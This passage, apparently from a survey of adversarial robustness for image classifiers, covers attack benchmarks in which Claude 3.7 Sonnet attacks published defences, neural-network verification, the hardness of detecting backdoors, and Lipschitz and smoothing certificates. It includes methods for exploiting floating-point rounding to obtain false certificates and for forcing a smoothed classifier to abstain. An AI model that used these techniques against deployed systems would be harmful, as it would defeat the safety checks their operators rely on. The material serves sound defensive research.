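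Most failures had little to do with the defences' stability. An earlier version of the paper by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tracked how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got in attacking the 51 real implementations. It got 31 running in the required form, obtained usable slopes for 22, completed a working search step for 13, and succeeded with the full attack against 11. No model broke any of the 16 implementations written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

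Human testers face similar obstacles. Carlini and his co-authors tried to run the code from 211 papers on defences and succeeded with only 46. The others often failed because the software was outdated or the instructions were missing. This makes the claims in those papers hard to check, though Carlini and his co-authors stress that it does not make them wrong.

Even a perfect tester would not score 100% on this benchmark, because some defences provide real stability. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept just over half of its original accuracy under a 20-step attack, so it would count as unbroken on the benchmark. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack on their benchmark does not prove that a defence is ineffective, since they may have run the defence with poor settings or in a simplified form.

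## Proving that a trained network is stable

Unlike an attack, a verifier must account for every permitted perturbation, and there are infinitely many. This is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so the verifier can check the pieces instead of each perturbation.

### Stability as a search problem

PGD missed an adversarial example of the two-pixel network, whose score near a ship image is

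s = 6 − 0.25 · max(0, δ₁ − δ₂) − 0.5 · max(0, δ₂ − δ₁).

With a radius of 8 grey levels, a verifier must check whether any δ₁ and δ₂ between −8 and 8 make s zero or negative. If δ₁ is at least δ₂, only the first hidden unit is on, so s = 6 − 0.25(δ₁ − δ₂), which is never below 2. Otherwise only the second unit is on, so s = 6 − 0.5(δ₂ − δ₁), which falls to −2 at (−8, 8), the perturbation PGD missed. With a radius of 5, the lowest scores in the two cases are 3.5 and 1, which proves that the label stays "ship".

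For a larger network, the verifier uses two variables for each hidden unit, y for its value before the ReLU and z for its value after. The weights give linear equations between these variables, and an ℓ∞ threat model gives linear limits on the inputs. The verifier then adds the inequality "the score for frog is at least the score for ship" and looks for a solution. With ten labels, it does this once for each of the nine wrong labels.

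Only the condition z = max(0, y) is not linear. The verifier can split it into two linear cases, one where the unit is on (y ≥ 0 and z = y) and one where it is off (y ≤ 0 and z = 0). Once every unit has been assigned a case, the verifier can use linear programming, a fast standard method, to either find a counterexample or prove that none exists for that combination of cases. But each unit can double the number of combinations, so n units can produce 2ⁿ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

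Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) postponed these splits in *Reluplex*. Their program lets some pairs y and z violate the ReLU condition temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit only when necessary. They applied it to 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Among other things, they proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

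### How hard the search can be

Katz and colleagues also showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a given ReLU network satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Anyone can check a proposed input by running the network. But a method that always answered the question quickly would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Stability means that no input satisfies the constraints, and questions of this reversed kind are co-NP-complete.

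*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by building a network that encodes a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable has an input between 0 and 1. For variable a, the first hidden layer measures how far the input is above ½, which counts towards "a", or below ½, which counts towards "not a". The next layer adds up the three terms of each clause and caps the sum at 1, and the output is the total over all clauses. If the inputs are zeros and ones, the output is the number of clauses they satisfy. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output.

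Suppose a classifier answers "frog" when this output is above m − ½ and "ship" otherwise. It answers "ship" for an image whose values are all ½, because the output is 0. The classifier is stable at that image within an ℓ∞ radius of ½ exactly when no choice of true and false satisfies every clause. So a fast complete verifier would solve every such logical puzzle quickly, and the networks need only 4n + 2m + 1 units.

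Approximating the radius is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures changes to the input with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. It proves that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of units n can always certify a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, unless all problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9, but the theorem describes how the factor grows with n and doesn't settle what is possible at that particular size. It also doesn't cover the ℓ∞ norm.

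Wurm classifies several other security questions about ReLU networks. These are co-NP-complete, like stability:

- Non-interference: does the output ignore the inputs that are meant to stay secret?
- Monotonicity: does raising a certain input never lower the output?
- Counterfactual fairness: does the label stay the same when a protected attribute is switched?
- Inversion: do all inputs that lead to a given range of outputs lie close together, so that the output gives the input away?

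Each of these problems is to decide whether a property holds for all inputs. A backdoor trigger is a small patch that forces a chosen label on every image carrying it. Detecting one means deciding whether *there is* a patch that works *for all* images, and even checking a single candidate patch is co-NP-complete. Wurm proves that when the patch values come from a finite list, as 8-bit pixel values do, detection is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. A 3 × 3-pixel colour patch has about 10⁶⁵ possible settings. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists doubt, no method can replace the search over patches with a polynomial number of stability checks.

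Faults in the stored weights, such as bits flipped by radiation, cause a different difficulty. The constraints then multiply unknown weights by unknown signals, so they are no longer linear. Wurm proves that verification under such faults can be as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations, even for networks without any ReLU. (All these results concern the time an algorithm needs; over the real numbers, some questions about networks are undecidable.)

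The theorems show that a fast method must fail on some networks, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. The network for logical formulas was designed so that every input could fall on either side of a threshold. In a trained network, many units stay on, or stay off, under every permitted perturbation of a photograph, so a verifier doesn't need to split on them. The results for the ACAS Xu networks are encouraging. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days and that some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 questions about these networks, taking at most 116 seconds per question.

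Hard cases do not depend on rare, exact combinations of weights, though. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding random noise to every weight does not make complete verification fast on average.

### Interval bounds

A verifier can avoid splitting altogether if it accepts looser bounds. Interval analysis replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it, and carries these ranges through the layers. This takes only about twice as much work as running the network. (Brau and colleagues describe two other ways to avoid the search, certificates from Lipschitz bounds and from votes over noisy copies of an image, but both work best with classifiers built for them.)

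The loss of precision is already visible in the function

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1.

Both units are on, so the true value is always (x + 1) − x = 1. Interval analysis bounds the first term between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it bounds the difference between 0 and 2. It bounds each term separately even though both depend on the same x, and the difference could reach 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and 0 in the second. If the classifier needed a value above 0.5 to answer "ship", an interval verifier would return "unknown" even though the label is stable.

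Such losses accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose each unit adds up 100 signals with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. The squared weights sum to 1, so independent signals keep roughly the same size. But the absolute weights sum to 10, so an interval can become ten times as wide in each layer. ReLU units cut off the negative half of very wide intervals, but growth by a factor of 5 per layer still makes them more than 15,000 times as wide after six layers.

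### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear bounds keep track of how each value depends on the input. If a unit is always on or always off, its output is already linear. If its value y can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Weng and colleagues use α = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. Working backwards from the output, the verifier replaces each unit by whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only a linear function of the input remains. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball is as easy to compute as the worst case of a linear classifier.

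For the function above, this method gives exactly 1. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' certified radii were within a factor of two to three of the exact radii that Reluplex found, and their programs ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. The programs also handled networks with over 10,000 units in tens of seconds on a single processor core.

But linear bounds are not always exact. The function

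h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

is a small bump that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and returns to 0 at x = 1. For x between −2 and 2, the methods give these ranges:

| Method | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1 |
| Intervals | −4 | 4 |
| Best linear bounds | −1 | 2 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 0 | 1 |

The lower bound of −1 comes from adding three linear bounds. The first term is at least x + 1, the second subtracts at most x + 2, and the third is at least 0. Splitting the middle unit at x = 0 removes the error. For negative x, only the first term is left, and it lies between 0 and 1. For positive x, the first two units are on, so h is 1 − x + ReLU(x − 1). The last term is at least x − 1 and at most x/2, so h is again between 0 and 1.

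Branch and bound applies this idea systematically:

1. Compute a linear lower bound on the gap between the right label's score and a wrong label's score. If it is positive, this wrong label cannot win.
2. Otherwise, run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
3. Otherwise, split an undecided unit into "on" and "off", and compute a new bound for each case.
4. Drop every case whose bound is positive, and continue splitting the others.

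Dropping a case also removes all the cases it would have split into, so the search may examine far fewer than 2ⁿ cases. If every unit has been split, the network is linear in each remaining case, and linear programming gives an exact answer. The method is therefore complete, given enough time.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. It tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent, as if training them, to make the bound as high as possible. The β stands for additional adjustable numbers that add the conditions "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" to the bound. For smaller networks, the program also uses a solver for mixed-integer programming, which represents "on" and "off" by a variable equal to 1 or 0.

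### What relaxations can and cannot prove

The range −1 to 2 for the bump is the tightest that any method can prove if it encloses each ReLU separately in the smallest possible convex region, so no choice of slopes can improve it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman and colleagues measured how much this limit matters by solving the best relaxation of this kind exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The exact solutions hardly reduced the gap between the sizes of the perturbations that attacks found and the radii that faster verifiers had already proved. Verifiers can get past this limit by splitting or by adding constraints that link several units, known as cutting planes, which α,β-CROWN also uses.

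The barrier applies to a given network, but another network that computes nearly the same function may be much easier to verify. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds, on every box of inputs in the region, are within that tolerance of the function's true range. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a version for the rounded arithmetic that computers use in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any robust ideal classifier on these rounded numbers, there is a network that gives the same answers and that interval analysis can prove robust.

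*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presents a seemingly opposite result. For every network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove.

A small example shows how both can be true. Let the inputs −2, 0 and 2 have the labels "frog", "ship" and "frog". A classifier can be stable at all three for every radius below 1. For any a from 0 up to but not including 1, let k = 1/(1 − a) and let the network answer "ship" when

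s(x) = 1 − k · ReLU(x − a) − k · ReLU(−x − a)

is positive. This happens exactly for x between −1 and 1, so every one of these networks is stable at all three inputs for every radius below 1. At the middle input, however, interval analysis allows for both terms being subtracted at once, so it proves stability only for radii below (1 + a)/2. With a = 0 this is 0.5, with a = 0.9 it is 0.95, and with a = 0.99 it is 0.995. For every radius below 1 there is a network that intervals can certify, but each network has a limit of its own below 1.

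The example also suggests why training rarely finds networks that are easy to verify. All these networks agree on the label of every input, so they have the same accuracy and robust accuracy. The network with a = 0 has the smallest weights, since a = 0.99 requires k = 100. Gradient descent's implicit bias towards small weights would therefore, if anything, favour the network that is hardest to certify with intervals. The existence theorems avoid this problem by building a network from the ideal function, which a developer knows only through a sample.

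### Training for provable bounds

Developers can instead make tight bounds part of the training objective. Interval training computes a range that contains each score under every permitted perturbation of a training image. It calculates the loss from the lowest score in the right label's range and the highest score in each other label's range. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, unlike the loss found by PGD, so a value below log 2 proves that the label is correct and stable at that image.

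Interval training pays for this with accuracy. It penalises every network with wide intervals, including those that are actually stable, such as the network with a = 0 above. A current method, MTL-IBP, therefore minimises a mixture,

(1 − c) × loss under attack + c × interval loss,

with c between 0 and 1. A small c puts less pressure on the intervals and leaves more of the proof to a complete verifier after training.

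Hwang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best provably robust networks for CIFAR-10 reached less than 63% accuracy, compared with over 99% for ordinary networks. Ladner and colleagues give newer figures for seven-layer MTL-IBP networks, which the verifier α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Undecided |
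|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified score than the narrower one, but it may be more robust. Its robust accuracy on these images is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the narrower network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%. Verification took 1.4 million seconds on the wide network's undecided images alone, which is more than 16 days if run one after another.

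At 8/255, better verifiers would hardly help. Only 1.34% of the images are undecided, and the certified network's robust accuracy cannot exceed 36.83% even if it is stable on all of them. The leading adversarially trained network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same radius, although that score is unproved. The certified network's low score comes almost entirely from its own errors and instability, so most of the accuracy given up for provability at this radius is lost in training.

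### The 2026 verification competition

The VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers every year on the same questions and on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among thirteen programs and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved 1,982 claims and refuted 1,182 with counterexamples. These are its results on four of the benchmarks:

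| Benchmark | Weights per network | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects, moving camera) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |

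These rates are not robust accuracies, because the organisers of each benchmark chose the questions. For CIFAR-100, they left out images on which a simple linear bound could already prove the network stable. In MetaRoom, some camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark had 60 questions about the MTL-IBP networks, including 18 questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. With about six minutes per question, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60.

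The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million weights, but the competition included only 18 questions about it, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers had only about 70,000 weights because their attention layers are harder to bound, and the permitted perturbation was only 1/255. A deliberately simple program, which runs PGD and then computes linear bounds without splitting, proved 120 of the 121 provable claims about a set of malware classifiers but none of those about the CIFAR-100 classifiers.

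The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions. Its two developers had an AI programming agent, Claude Code, write it over two months. The judges found no wrong answers from it on the main track. Eight other verifiers each gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one.

### Proofs and rounding

Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds after almost every operation. Suppose a classifier outputs "ship" when the score ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ is above 0.5 and "frog" otherwise, and x lies between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic the score equals x, so a verifier can prove that the output is always "ship". In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds x + 10⁸ to 10⁸, which makes the score 0 and the output "frog" for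 every x in the range.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but rounding can matter for them too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard looked for images that a complete verifier only just accepted as stable, where a tiny numerical error is enough to change the result. They found perturbed versions of such images, within the certified radius, that the running network misclassified. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

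One fix is to require a safety margin. When a computer adds n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the total error is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ × n times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For the ship-and-frog classifier with 3,072 weights of +1 or −1 and pixel values averaging one half, this is about 0.28. A proof that the exact score stays above 0.5 therefore also guarantees that the score computed by the program stays positive. For deep networks, the error bound must be carried through every layer, which makes it looser. The verifier's own calculations also need protection from rounding errors, for example by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

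Another repair is to reason about the rounded operations directly, as Hwang and colleagues do. Rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger, so if interval analysis performs the same operations as the network, in the same order and with the same rounding, its limits are valid for the results the computer actually produces. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum, so the proof may not hold for software that rearranges the additions. An exact search over rounded arithmetic may also be harder than one over real numbers. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in finite precision is PSPACE-complete for some specifications, and PSPACE is believed to contain much harder problems than NP.

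VNN-COMP had to account for rounding in its rules. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the input limits by a small amount, so the judges could count two verifiers as correct when one proved a claim and the other refuted it. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against a verifier that proved the claim only if it satisfies the input limits exactly and produces the wrong output when the judges run the network in a fixed software version. A counterexample that succeeds only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still earns points for the verifier that found it.

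The judges can rerun a counterexample, but they have no comparable way to check a proof. They can detect a false claim of stability only if another verifier finds a counterexample or the answer was known in advance. Some benchmarks therefore contain hidden counterexamples or logical formulas with known answers. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every verifier to output a proof that others can check. Such a check would still have to account for rounding in the program that runs the network.

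## Classifiers built to come with a certificate

A complete verifier may need to search for minutes to check a single image, and it cannot make an unstable network stable. Two families of classifiers avoid this search because their design limits how quickly the output can change as the image changes. For a Lipschitz network, the certificate comes from the scores already computed for the image. For randomised smoothing, it comes from a vote over noisy copies of the image. Both mainly certify ℓ2 radii, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes them as the best current methods for that norm.

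### A radius from the margin

Suppose a network's ten scores form a vector F(x) whose Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is L. A perturbation of length r then moves this vector by at most L·r. To change the label, an attacker has to close the margin M between the winning score and another one. The shortest way is to lower the winner by M/2 and raise the other score by M/2, which moves the vector by M/√2. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

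M / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.42, three times the common benchmark radius of 36/255, or 0.14. An attacker limited to 0.42 can change a single value by 108 grey levels, but can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by only about two levels each. (If L is measured in the ℓ∞ norm instead, both scores can move by L·r at once, and the ℓ∞ radius is M/(2L).)

A large margin does little to guarantee stability if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues give the example of an ordinary 56-layer network that classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, though the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

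Every ordinary feed-forward ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and an upper bound on it is easy to compute. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch an input. ReLU units never stretch anything, so the product of the spectral norms is a valid L for the whole network. But this product can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Without the ReLU units, the two layers together change nothing, but the product of their constants is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million, which makes the certified radius a million times too small.

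Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the input and preserve all lengths. Each has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them.

### Three ways to enforce the bound

Parseval networks, an early design from 2017, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the norm squares and adds up all entries. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. It competes with the classification loss, though, so training ends near an orthogonal matrix and seldom at one. If each of 20 layers can stretch its input by a factor of 1.02, the whole network may stretch it by 1.49, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 may be 49% too large.

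Parameterisation removes this error by letting training adjust a free matrix θ while the layer uses a transformed version of it that always satisfies the bound. One transformation is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, a single number a determines θ − θᵀ, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Gradient descent can therefore set a to any value, and the layer will not stretch its input. During training, the computer must evaluate the transformation and its slope at every step, but afterwards it can usually store the result. Convolutional layers, whose small shared set of weights is called a kernel, are harder to constrain. Several methods apply the transformation separately to each frequency of the image, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even when the network is only making predictions.

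The third approach changes the optimiser. It starts from an orthogonal matrix, discards the part of the gradient that points out of the set of orthogonal matrices, and takes a curved step that stays within the set. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this approach for networks with up to two billion weights. The curved step again requires a matrix exponential, but steps in large networks are so small that a few terms of the exponential's power series suffice, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still build up, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass over the data.

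This optimiser works on matrices, not convolution kernels, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block moves a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, so that neighbouring parts of the image can interact. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, +1 or −1. This is true for kernels much smaller than the image, but not in general. In a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves all lengths.

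The activation function between the linear layers also affects how tight the computed bound is. Computing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two linear layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of √2, so the computed bound is 2, although |x| has a constant of 1. Adding the input to the layer's output solves this problem, because x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of its signals and leaves the others unchanged.

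In principle, these restrictions need not reduce accuracy when there are two well-separated classes. If ships and frogs are at least 2r apart, an image can be scored by subtracting its distance to the nearest ship from its distance to the nearest frog and halving the result. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it is at least r at every ship and at most −r at every frog. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Murari and co-authors that networks with such added inputs can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region. Some network of this kind therefore certifies nearly the full radius r at every ship and frog. As with the existence theorems for interval bounds, a developer would need the complete classes to construct it. It is still unknown whether the approximation result extends to networks with several outputs.

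### Training for large margins

An ordinary network can enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights, without moving its decision boundary. When the Lipschitz constant L is fixed at 1, a larger margin gives a larger certificate. The training loss must explicitly reward large margins, or the network's certificates may be valid but close to zero.

For a target radius ε and L = 1, the simplest such loss is max(0, √2·ε − M), where M is now the right label's score minus the highest other score. At ε = 36/255 the target margin is 0.2, so an image with a margin of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the loss and one with a margin of 0.3 adds nothing. GloRo instead adds an eleventh label, "uncertified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus 0.2. If "ship" scores 0.9 and "frog" 0.75, "uncertified" has the highest score, 0.95, and the ordinary classification loss counts this as an error. The EMMA loss, which LipNeXt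 uses, focuses on the closest wrong label for each image. BRONet, a Lipschitz network from 2025, is trained with less weight on images whose margins are already well above the target.

These losses also determine how a network balances accuracy against stability. AOL, a 2022 design, came with a loss that favours larger radii. It is less accurate than later networks on unperturbed images, but it certifies more images at a radius of 108/255 when all the networks are trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images.

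### Why attention has no finite bound

A transformer's attention layers replace each token (the numbers representing one image patch) with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the layer's slope grows with the size of its input.

Suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, m and −m. Let the first token's output be the average of all three, with weights proportional to exp(x₁xⱼ), where x₁ is the first token and xⱼ is the token being weighted. At x₁ = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in x₁ moves weight from −m to m, and the output rises by (1 + 2m²)/3 times that increase. This factor is 67 for m = 10 and 6,667 for m = 100, so no finite constant bounds it for all inputs.

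Pixel values have limits, so a bound exists for any particular network on actual images, but it may be enormous. Replacing the products with squared distances gives a finite constant that grows with the number of tokens. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar problem because its slope becomes arbitrarily large when the values in a token are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt adapts its overall layout from LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. It takes some ideas from transformer-era designs but leaves out attention.

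### Certified scores in 2026

The following figures from Hu and colleagues are for CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
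| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one but has lower certified scores at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-weight network's certified score at radius 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. But more data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified robust accuracy.

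On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified robust accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, has an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified robust accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2%. With 400 of the ImageNet classes and a fixed depth of 32 layers, making the network four times as wide raised its certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. This is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law that fitting data smoothly requires many weights, but does not test it.

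These scores cannot be compared with those of the interval-trained networks, which use the ℓ∞ norm. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image may change, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees stability only for changes of up to about 0.65 grey levels per value.

### When the computed bound is wrong

Since the certificate divides by L, any underestimate of L makes the radius too large. The power method, a common way to estimate spectral norms, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early and returns 1.9 instead of 2 in each of 20 layers, the certified radius is 2.8 times too large. Gram iteration avoids this error because it approaches the true value from above.

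A formal check of GloRo's reference software found exploitable faults. Brau and colleagues describe one demonstration in which the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than would be possible if those certifications were correct.

Even a correct L applies only to exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program. The program computed exactly, but the network it certified rounded its results. An attacker who chooses the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray fixes this by keeping the exact network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounding how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. If rounding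 moves each score by at most 0.01, a computed margin of 0.6 guarantees an exact margin of 0.58, and rounding at the perturbed image can reduce the margin by another 0.02. With L = 1, the certified radius shrinks from 0.42 to 0.40.

LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. Brau and colleagues therefore warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline.

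### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can start from any base classifier f. It makes many noisy copies of the image by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value, then uses f to label each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy. Lecuyer and co-authors first proved a guarantee for g, using tools from differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius around the image within which g's label is guaranteed not to change, given only the probabilities of f's labels under the noise.

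Let f give the most likely label to a noisy copy with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same label for every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Setting p_B to 1 − p_A is always safe and simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote for "ship", the radius is 0.64.

The proof works by finding the base classifier f that is most favorable to an attacker. Suppose the attacker shifts the image by δ, and we know only that f labels 90% of the noisy copies of the original image "ship" and the other 10% "frog". The worst "frog" region is the one that gains the most probability from the shift, so it contains the points whose probability density grows by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, that factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ and grows with that distance,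 so the worst region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

In that direction the noise is a single normal variable, so the boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 0.64, from the original image. After the shift, the share of votes for "ship" is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ). A shift of 0.3 reduces it to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. For any longer shift, some base classifier has the same vote at the original image but a different winner at the shifted one, so no proof that uses only the vote can give a larger radius.

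The Gaussian inequality behind the argument that adversarial examples are inevitable relies on the same worst case. If f is wrong on 1% of the noisy copies, then by that inequality half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. At the same error rate, Cohen and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the majority vote withstands any perturbation shorter than 2.33σ. Individual noisy copies can therefore be easy to flip even when the vote is stable.

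Smoothing does not improve a linear classifier with two labels. When the ship-and-frog classifier, with weights of +1 and −1, gives a score of 20, its boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 20/√3,072, or 0.36. With σ = 0.25, 92.6% of the noisy copies keep their label, and the formula gives 0.36 again. In general, a smoothed classifier can be treated as a Lipschitz classifier because, as Brau and colleagues point out, Φ⁻¹ of each label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however erratic f is.

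### Certification by sampling

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares of a large network, so a program has to estimate them. Cohen and colleagues certify an image as follows:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Label 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit for p_A that is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
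4. If the limit is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a label chosen for its high count in one sample tends to have a share of that sample that is higher than its true probability. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "ship" at σ = 0.25. The lower limit on p_A is then about 98.9%, and the certified radius is 0.57. If p_A were known to be exactly 99%, the certified radius would be 0.58.

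A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. The program compares the vote counts of the two most frequent labels and abstains if chance could explain the difference. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, it answers when the vote is 70 to 30 and abstains when it is 60 to 40. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by finding a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the most likely label unchanged but makes the vote almost tied, so that the program often abstains.

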